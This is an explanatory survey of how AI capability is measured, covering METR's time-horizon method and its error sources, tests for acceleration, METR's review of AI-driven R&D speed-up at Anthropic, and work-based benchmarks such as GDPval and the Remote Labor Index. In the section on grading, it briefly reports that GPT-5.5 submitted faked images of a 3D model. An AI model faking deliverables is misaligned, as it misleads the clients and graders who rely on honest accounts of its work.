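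The curve also doesn't explain why models fail at long tasks. One simple theory is that a model has the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. Its chance of success would then be 0.5^(t/h), which halves each time the task gets longer by h. With a two-hour horizon, it would succeed on 6% of eight-hour tasks instead of the curve's 23%, and its 80% horizon would be 39 minutes instead of 24.

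METR's results for Opus 4.6 don't fit a constant risk of failure well. The model's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, while a constant risk would imply nearly four hours. The risk could still be constant within each task, because tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, and mixing easy and hard tasks flattens the curve of success against task length. Running the same task repeatedly can help separate the two explanations, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* lists several things that could bias the answer, including errors in the human completion times and removing tasks because of how models did on them.

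### Why the margins of error are so wide

METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The extra tasks in version 1.1 narrowed the interval to about 3 to 12 hours, but the interval for the next model, Opus 4.6, was 5.3 to 66 hours.

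Intervals widen near the top of the suite because a 50% point is easiest to locate with many tasks on both sides of it, and version 1.1 had no tasks longer than 30 hours. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the results put a lower limit on its horizon but barely constrain the upper limit.

Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because some of the error cancels. Even so, Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

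When tasks are scarce, the choice of curve matters too. In an analysis that METR (2026) published in March, Alexander Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's results, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts three times as heavily in the fit as one on a task with a predicted rate of 90% (the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the predicted failure rate, which is 6.9 for the first and 2.3 for the second). A few careless mistakes on easy tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. Barry's change removed those mistakes, so the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

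Until 3 March 2026, METR's program also mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Barry fitted about a dozen reasonable curves to Opus 4.6's results. The 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of about 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, though nearly all stayed inside METR's published interval. A version with the same slope for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, which suggests that METR doesn't have enough data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

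A few tasks can affect the horizon estimate as much as the choice of curve. When Barry used only METR's private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from five public machine-learning tasks, including one that the previous model failed every time and Opus 4.6 completed every time. Public tasks may have been in the model's training data, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorization. Barry thinks task selection is the largest source of uncertainty overall.

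### Tasks too long to time many people on

Human times are hardest to get for long tasks, which matter most for measuring new models. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours of specialist work, and some people would fail. In version 1.1, METR had successful human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. For the others, it relied on estimates by researchers, who sometimes consulted an expert. Harder suites make this problem worse, since a single 27-hour task takes a person more than three working days.

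METR can check the accuracy of such estimates on tasks for which it also has actual times. Barry found that about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A single timed attempt was only slightly better, with 80% within a factor of three. Averaging four timed attempts reduces the factor to about 1.6.

Errors of this size don't simply cancel, because the tasks with the longest estimates will tend to be those that researchers overestimated, just as the highest scorers on a noisy exam tend to have been lucky. If a task estimated at 20 hours really takes 10, a model that passes it is credited with completing a task twice as long as the one it did.

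To estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths, Barry added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. With the standard curve, this gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published value. He warns against relying on the exact number, because adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A cruder check, capping all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

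AI models' results are another clue to a task's difficulty. If several models with two-hour horizons reliably complete a task that researchers rated at 20 hours, the task is probably easier than its rating. Item response theory can combine this evidence with the estimated time. But the models' results reflect difficulty for AI, and a task that is easy for AI may still take a person 20 hours, so researchers would have to time people to check the rating.

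### Errors that shift the horizon but not the trend

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post from 29 November, examined how errors in the human completion times affect METR's results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

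The trend is more robust because timing the tasks with slower people would shift the line without changing its slope. If METR hired people who took 2.3 times as long on every task, every model's horizon would also be 2.3 times as long. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line would move up by 1.2 doublings. An estimate of when models reach a particular horizon would then be off by about eight months with a seven-month doubling time, and by about four months with the new one.

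METR ignores failed human attempts when it measures a task's length, so if three people finish a task in about three hours and a fourth gives up after ten, METR counts it as a three-hour task. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, including the failures raised horizons by 28–47%. Kwa had already acknowledged that including them would lengthen the tasks, but said that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. Most of Barry's corrections would lower horizons, so it isn't clear whether METR's published horizons are too high or too low.

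An error that grows with task length could also change the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people on harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. Suppose models' horizons rise from four minutes to four hours in three years, doubling every 6.1 months. If the people who did the long tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, the final horizon would be eight hours by the standard of the short tasks, and the doubling time would be 5.2 months.

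Kwa answers that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. An error of one doubling at the far end changes a trend that long by only about 7%. This defends the trend since 2019 well, but it is less convincing for recent trends, which cover fewer doublings and rely more on long tasks that nobody has timed. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that, for this reason, METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

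### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The time horizon metric is based on the assumption that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 models. They estimated how hard each task was for AI using item response theory, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time instead of assuming a straight line.

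Difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but it barely changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Where difficulty barely rises with task length, small improvements can produce large jumps in the horizon. For example, a model that succeeds on 52% of three-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks has a horizon of around ten minutes. If it improves by two percentage points on everything, its horizon becomes 30 minutes.

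Nguyen and Fithian's approach predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight-line method on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. The approach moved some of those models' estimated horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. In March, Barry had listed a change of this kind among the things he hadn't yet tried, and guessed that it was unlikely to move estimates outside those intervals.

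The effect on today's models is much smaller. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models in the data, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also found, in METR's favor, that their own estimates of each model's general ability were almost identical to METR's numbers when put on METR's scale (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line cuts through the flat stretch, so its horizons rise smoothly with ability even where a true time horizon would jump.

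METR's numbers may thus be a better measure of ability on software tasks than of time. They still work for ranking models or plotting a trend, but the unit loses some of its appeal, since "ten minutes" may not be the task length at which the model actually succeeds 50% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian warn that other flat or steep stretches could exist among tasks longer than a day, where nobody has enough data to check.

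### Other kinds of work

The results so far mostly concern software tasks. In a 2025 follow-up, METR applied its method to other fields and found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, but Kwa reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. A model with a two-hour horizon on software tasks would have had a horizon of one to three minutes on visual computer use. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

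If both horizons double every seven months, a gap of 40 to 100 times is a lag of three to four years. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the lag would be 19 to 24 months. The gap may well have changed since 2025, because newer models are much better at using computers. METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

In some fields a time horizon may not make sense. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that Matthias Mertens and colleagues found human time to be a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI had a similar result with SWE-Lancer, a test made of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect how long it takes, but it didn't predict whether a model would succeed.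 Kwa says he still doesn't know why. The result is especially awkward because METR found a strong relationship between human time and AI success in its own data on software tasks.

### Are the tasks too unrealistic?

Many people treat METR's chart as evidence about the whole economy. Nathan Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* (Transformer) that posts about the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. He quotes the AI Futures Project, which called the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

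Critics object that METR's tasks are too unlike real work to support such claims. METR itself describes the tasks on its results page as much "cleaner" than real work, and says that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic grader. Kwa adds that developers can train models on anything a program can grade. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than those AI companies use for training, which he considers hard.

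METR responds that the slope of the trend matters more than any model's exact horizon. This argument holds if more realistic tasks would shorten every model's horizon by about the same factor, because the line would move down without changing its slope. The slope is also unchanged when the human times are all wrong by the same proportion. But if models are improving faster on clean tasks than on messy ones, the argument fails. That is a real possibility because models are trained on gradable tasks, and results from a suite made up mostly of such tasks can't rule it out.

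## Measuring whether progress is speeding up

Suppose the best model's score on a test rises from 80% to 90%, then 95%, then 97.5% in successive years. Progress could count as slowing down or speeding up, depending on what an analyst plots.

| Year | Score | Error rate | Log-odds | Tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 1.39 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 2.20 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 2.94 | 13.5 |
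| 4 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 3.66 | 27.4 |

The last column is the number of tasks in a row that the model could complete half the time, if its mistakes were independent (ln 0.5 ÷ ln of the score). The yearly gains shrink from 10 to 5 to 2.5 when measured in percentage points. They are nearly constant in log-odds (0.81, 0.75 and 0.72), and they grow from 3.5 to 6.9 to 13.9 in consecutive tasks. The error rate halves every year.

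Every column puts the models in the same order, which is all an ordinal scale requires. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps also represent equal amounts. The claim that AI improved faster this year than last year requires an interval scale because it compares the sizes of two gains.

### Whether AI capability has an interval scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that test scores can rank models but don't measure how much better one is than another. A score reflects how well a model answers a certain kind of question, which is only loosely related to the ability people care about. If Alice gets 6 out of 10 on a math test and Bob gets 4, Alice is probably better at math, but nobody would conclude that she is 50% better.

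Whether two gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) count as equal depends on the index's logistic curve. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and that it fit the data about equally well (both had an R² of about 0.87). So the data can't show which spacing is right. Lewis accepts that a different curve would change the details of the trend more than its overall shape.

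METR's time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis thinks that treating them as a measure of capability leads to absurd results. By the figures he uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the upgrade to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the upgrade is 1.3, compared with 6.4 for the earlier climb from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Opus 4.5. That result sounds more sensible, but anyone who prefers doublings for this reason is choosing the scale by intuition.

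Lewis also found that a model's horizon about doubles with each additional 6 percentage points of METR's tasks it completes. Progress that looks steady when plotted as a success rate therefore looks exponential when plotted in hours. He suggests that this is because the time people take to complete tasks grows exponentially as the tasks get harder for them.

One practical response is to plot something that matters in its own right, and Lewis thinks money is the least bad choice. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This growth clearly sped up, because a dollar was worth about the same in each of those years.

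The combined revenue of several companies can grow faster each year even if each company's growth rate stays the same. Suppose one company has revenue of $10 billion that triples every year, and another has $1 billion that grows tenfold every year. Over three years, their combined revenue goes from $11 billion to $40 billion, $190 billion and $1,270 billion, growing 3.6-fold, then 4.8-fold, then 6.7-fold. Todd thinks something like this has happened, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold.

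Sudden changes are also less sensitive to the choice of scale than gradual ones. Smoothly stretching a scale can bend a straight trend into a curve, but it can't remove a sharp corner unless the scale changes abruptly at the same point. So if several measures all turn upward at about the same time, the cause is either a real change in AI or a change in the tests that affected all the measures.

### Testing for a break in a trend

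The usual way to look for such a corner is to fit one straight line to the scores, then fit two lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying different dates for the breakpoint. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they are more flexible, so the analyst has to penalize the extra flexibility. A common method is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, S is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of quantities the analyst has to estimate. A single line has two (a starting level and a slope), and two joined lines have four (a starting level, two slopes and a breakpoint). The analyst chooses the fit with the lower BIC. Suppose there are 20 models and a single line gives S = 100, for a BIC of 38.2. If two joined lines reduce S to 60, their BIC is 34.0, which supports a break. If they reduce S only to 80, their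 BIC is 39.7, and the analyst chooses the single line.

Ho and colleagues used a simpler rule. Their program finds the best breakpoint, divides the slope after it by the slope before it, and flags an acceleration if the ratio exceeds a threshold. To test how quickly the rule detects an acceleration, they simulated years of benchmark scores in which models suddenly began to improve faster. With moderate noise, the program detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

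Noise affected detection time more than any other factor tested. Raising it from 0.5 to 4 times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. The program detected the acceleration 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The program also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations without an acceleration, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI progress has sped up, and that the program would detect a real acceleration 90% of the time. An alarm would then raise the chance only to 37% (0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.304)). Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

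### The 2024 speed-up

When Ho and colleagues ran the program on real scores, it placed a break in April 2024. The best models gained 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 afterward, or 1.95 times as fast, just under the threshold of 2 that the researchers had set. They note that METR had found a possible change at around the same time, when the doubling time for time horizons fell from seven months to four.

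Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a more thorough study. It covers ECI, METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), an index built from several math benchmarks, and an index built from the machine-learning test WeirdML. Epoch AI fit eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

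Epoch AI fit each curve to the earliest data and checked its predictions, mainly over the following six months, rather than relying on how well it fit the past. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. This partly avoids Lewis's objection, because a curve can be useful for predicting future scores even if nobody knows what the intervals mean.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. The best predictions came from fitting one trend line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to all other models. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, brought a one-time jump in scores and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when Epoch AI filled in the days between releases, so more frequent releases alone don't explain it.

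Several other curves did almost as well on each measure, and some of them keep getting steeper. Epoch AI therefore couldn't estimate the growth rate precisely or tell whether the pace rose once or is still rising. It also couldn't isolate the cause, because developers began using more computing at test time and more reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) within the same few months.

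WeirdML showed no speed-up. This may be because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which isn't what developers have recently been training models for. There may also be too little data to reveal a break, since it covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

The three measures that showed a speed-up mostly test programming and mathematics. Computers can grade work in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Business plans and legal strategies are harder to check, so the 2024 speed-up may have been much smaller for that kind of work.

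### How changing the tests can create or hide a break

Lewis thinks changes in the benchmarks could have produced the 2024 break. Many new benchmarks of multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. By his rough calculation, the average slope of ECI benchmarks from 2024 onward is about 1.5 times that of earlier ones. On a benchmark with a steeper slope, the same gain in capability produces a bigger gain in score.

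METR's tasks have a similar division. Most of the easiest quarter are single actions, while most of the rest take many steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its score on single actions rises by 5 points, but its score on ten-step tasks rises from 35% to 60%. Progress would therefore seem to speed up as models moved from single actions to longer tasks, and Lewis finds that the trend does bend at about that point.

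This argument is weaker for ECI than for time horizons because ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which should correct for the difference if the logistic curve is right. METR's formula has no separate slopes for different kinds of task. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The lack of a speed-up on WeirdML fits his explanation, but also fits both of Epoch AI's. Since the break coincided with a change in how developers trained models, at least some of the speed-up was probably real, although its size is less certain.

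Replacing an entire set of tests can distort a trend more directly. Costa checked this with seven models that METR had measured on both its original task suite and version 1.1. He fit this line:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, switching suites multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, and the doubling time stays the same. Costa found a β of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Models whose horizons doubled four times on the old suite should show 4.8 doublings on the new one, which is 28-fold growth instead of 16-fold. An analyst who used the old suite for early models and the new suite for later ones would see the pace rise by about a fifth, even if progress had been steady.

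The opposite error can hide an acceleration. If the pace of progress doubled just as testers switched to a suite with a β of 0.5, the trend would look unchanged.

Seven models are too few to measure the distortion well. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a distortion of about 25%. Detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 shared models, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Fewer would be enough if testers chose models from across the whole range. The distortion may also be larger than it looks, because random errors in the old horizons tend to pull β toward zero and Costa's simple method doesn't correct for that.

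His comparison of two knowledge tests, MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, again depends on the choice of scale. For the six models with scores on both, β is 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 in the logarithm of the score. Switching tests would leave the pace almost unchanged in log-odds but nearly double it in the logarithm of the score.

### Anthropic's internal index as a warning sign

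A company can avoid some of these problems because it can run the same tests on all of its own models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic has its own version of ECI, often called AECI, and uses it to watch for acceleration. The method appears in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of unofficial notes on the system card (the safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic splits the trend at a particular earlier model and calculates:

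slope ratio = slope after the split ÷ slope before it

A ratio above 1 means that the trend has become steeper. The result depends on where Anthropic splits the trend, especially when there are few recent models. Suppose five models, released six months apart, score 100, 106, 112, 118 and 130. Splitting at the fourth model gives a slope of 12 points a year before the split and 24 after it, a ratio of 2. Splitting at the third lowers the later slope to 18 and the ratio to 1.5.

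In April, Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. According to an unofficial overview of the system card, the slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the split. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

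One very strong model isn't enough to tell whether the trend has become steeper or has jumped once. On a cybersecurity version of ECI, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. If this was a one-time jump, later models would stay about seven months ahead. If the pace had doubled, the lead would grow by a month each month and reach about 13 months after half a year.

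Anthropic is particularly interested in acceleration caused by AI, because models that speed up AI research could help produce better models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the company had not measured a lasting doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. A slope ratio of 2 would therefore meet this standard only if the faster pace lasted and AI was the cause.

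### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR investigated the same question from inside Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a detailed summary of the findings.

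METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized this by saying that Anthropic was developing AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how it relates to broader real-world ability.

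The main public evidence is AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including other developers' models reduced the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Understating earlier progress would make the acceleration look too large. For example, if AECI now rises by 15 points a year, the ratio is 1.9 if the earlier pace was 7.9 points a year, but 1.4 if it was 10.7.

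**Including Anthropic's unreleased models** had the opposite effect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before the most recent internal models were added. He thinks the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't check the internal models.

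METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. AI still can't make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR they saw "signs of life."

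The 80% figure matters for Anthropic's warning threshold. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. On this simple accounting, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one, which is less than double. With the same 80% share, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one for AI alone to account for a doubling.

Anthropic is close enough to the threshold of 2 that people can disagree about which side it is on. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of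 the private indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that they seemed to have crossed it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic said it did this to keep other AI developers from using the evidence to speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not end the disagreement.

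METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models for free for the work, and METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR therefore has a reason to be gentle with Anthropic, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the acceleration, since that finding is unwelcome for a company with a warning threshold at 2.

### What the public record can show

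Without inside access, it is hard to tell whether models are improving faster because of better research or because of more compute. An analyst would need to know the training compute and capability of many models. Costa searched public records on 62 models for estimates of training compute and for METR's time horizons, a measure of capability, and found both for only seven.

The gaps in the data differ between downloadable and closed models. All 35 downloadable models in his sample had computing estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no computing estimate, including all those from 2026. Filling the gaps with averages would be a mistake, because companies choose what to disclose, and models without estimates may differ from the others in ways that affect the results. METR could rule out faster growth in training computing at Anthropic only because it saw the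 company's own data.

The capability measurements also come mostly from one source. Of the 71 measurements and estimates that Costa counted, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon program. He expresses this concentration as an effective number of sources, which is 1 divided by the sum of the sources' squared shares. Four equal sources would give 4. His sample has 16 named sources but an effective number of only 1.85. Costa selected the sample himself, so the exact figure would differ for another sample.

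Costa doesn't blame METR for this, and says that METR's careful documentation made his audit possible. But METR's measurements share tasks, graders and statistical methods, so a flaw in any of these could affect all 52 measurements. A second organization could expose such a flaw by measuring the same models over the same years with its own tasks.

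## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

A second organization could catch errors in METR's measurements, but it would still measure how well models do on tests. Employers and anyone who uses a trend in test scores to forecast full automation need to know whether a model that gets better at tests also gets better at work.

Companies that test job applicants have a similar problem. An accounting firm can defend its hiring test by showing that the questions cover the work accountants do, including the parts that are hard to mark. It can also show that applicants who do well on the test do well on other accounting tests. The best defense is to track the people it hires and show that the high scorers make fewer mistakes on the job.

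For AI benchmarks, the hardest evidence to get is that scores predict performance on real work, because someone has to have several models do the work and then judge the results. Agreement between benchmarks is easier to find but can mislead. Two benchmarks will agree if developers train their models for both, even if neither predicts performance on real work. Only about half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

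### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI designed GDPval to cover a broad range of work. The company started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote for a client. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

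The Remote Labor Index, from the two organizations behind Humanity's Last Exam, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already sold through the website Upwork, such as a 3D model of earbuds with five short animations. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and they pass the AI's work if a reasonable client would accept it. The reviewers grade blind, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), a short item on a Chinese technology site.

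Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare both tests with APEX-Agents, which the company Mercor based on investment banking, consulting and corporate law:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Freelancers had sold them | Experts wrote them to be hard for AI |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, video, audio, 3D models | Text answers |
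| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Files the model receives | Only what it needs | Only what it needs | Many irrelevant ones too |
| Grader | Human experts | Human experts | AI with a checklist |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval, beating the professional on 60% of the tasks and tying on 14%. The ordinary GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%, so the gap between the two models is 3 points if ties count as successes and 10 if they don't.

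Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that when the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent, from the company Manus, did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Tech Brew (2025) put the agent's notional earnings at $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2%, so the projects it completed paid about half the average price. Other agents' failures included empty or corrupt files and work that ignored part of the instructions.

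By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. Some of the improvement came from a better harness, in which a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and requesting changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. US export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the remaining 22.

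If the conditions were comparable, Fable 5.2's 41.3% in November means that the best score rose about 2.6-fold in a little over four months.

### Why one test gave 74% and another 4%

Task length could account for much of the gap in February, but not for a score as low as 4%, if the risk of failure is the same in every hour's worth of work. On that assumption, a model that succeeds on 74% of seven-hour tasks would succeed on 29% of 29-hour tasks (0.74^(29/7)).

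Other results make task length look even less important. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three tests, yet the best model scored only 30% on it. 新智元 also reports that the time people took on Remote Labor Index projects didn't predict how hard the projects were for AI, although it did for METR's software tasks.

The kind of output probably matters more. Models are generally weaker at visual work than at text, and the index includes only projects that reviewers can judge by looking or listening. Common design programs such as Photoshop didn't run in the Linux harness, so models had to use less capable substitutes. Brand and Burnham think the early results understated what the models could do. The testers later installed more software and allowed much more time, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%.

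GDPval's tasks are also tidier than real office work. Experts wrote them for the test and supplied the necessary files, whereas office workers often have to find the right files among many others. About 5% of the public tasks require a forecast or analysis of a period that is now over, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

The scoring rules explain little, since both tests let a model pass by matching the professional.

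None of these tests covers the whole economy, despite the names of the first two. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for comparing expensive models, but measuring how much of *all* work AI can do requires the omitted fields too.

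### Grading the whole result

A program can check whether new code passes its tests, but the person who maintains the software also cares whether the code is readable and fits in with the rest of the codebase. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result.

A drop like this can occur when code must meet several requirements at once. As a hypothetical example, if a model's code passes the tests 60% of the time and independently meets each of three other requirements 80% of the time, only 31% of it is acceptable (0.6 × 0.8³).

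On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of long business projects, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the grading criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on just 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Some work that misses a criterion would still be useful to a client, so 3% is a harsh measure, but it suggests that somebody would have to check nearly all of the model's work.

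Human graders are expensive, but AI graders aren't yet a good replacement. The Remote Labor Index tested AI graders and found that they ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 success rates of around 20%, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% from human graders. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the file and examining the shape.

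Some work has no definite right answer. The journalist Timothy Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that it may not be clear what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is any good.

METR added a few tasks of this kind to its November 2026 report. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models judged the quality of philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

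Models are improving at the judgment tasks too. A year earlier, their evaluation designs were "clearly below the bar," while Claude Opus 5.5's were "borderline above the bar." Clearing the bar presumably didn't require a design to be useful in practice, since METR couldn't use any of them. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that there are too few of these tasks to predict how fast models will improve.

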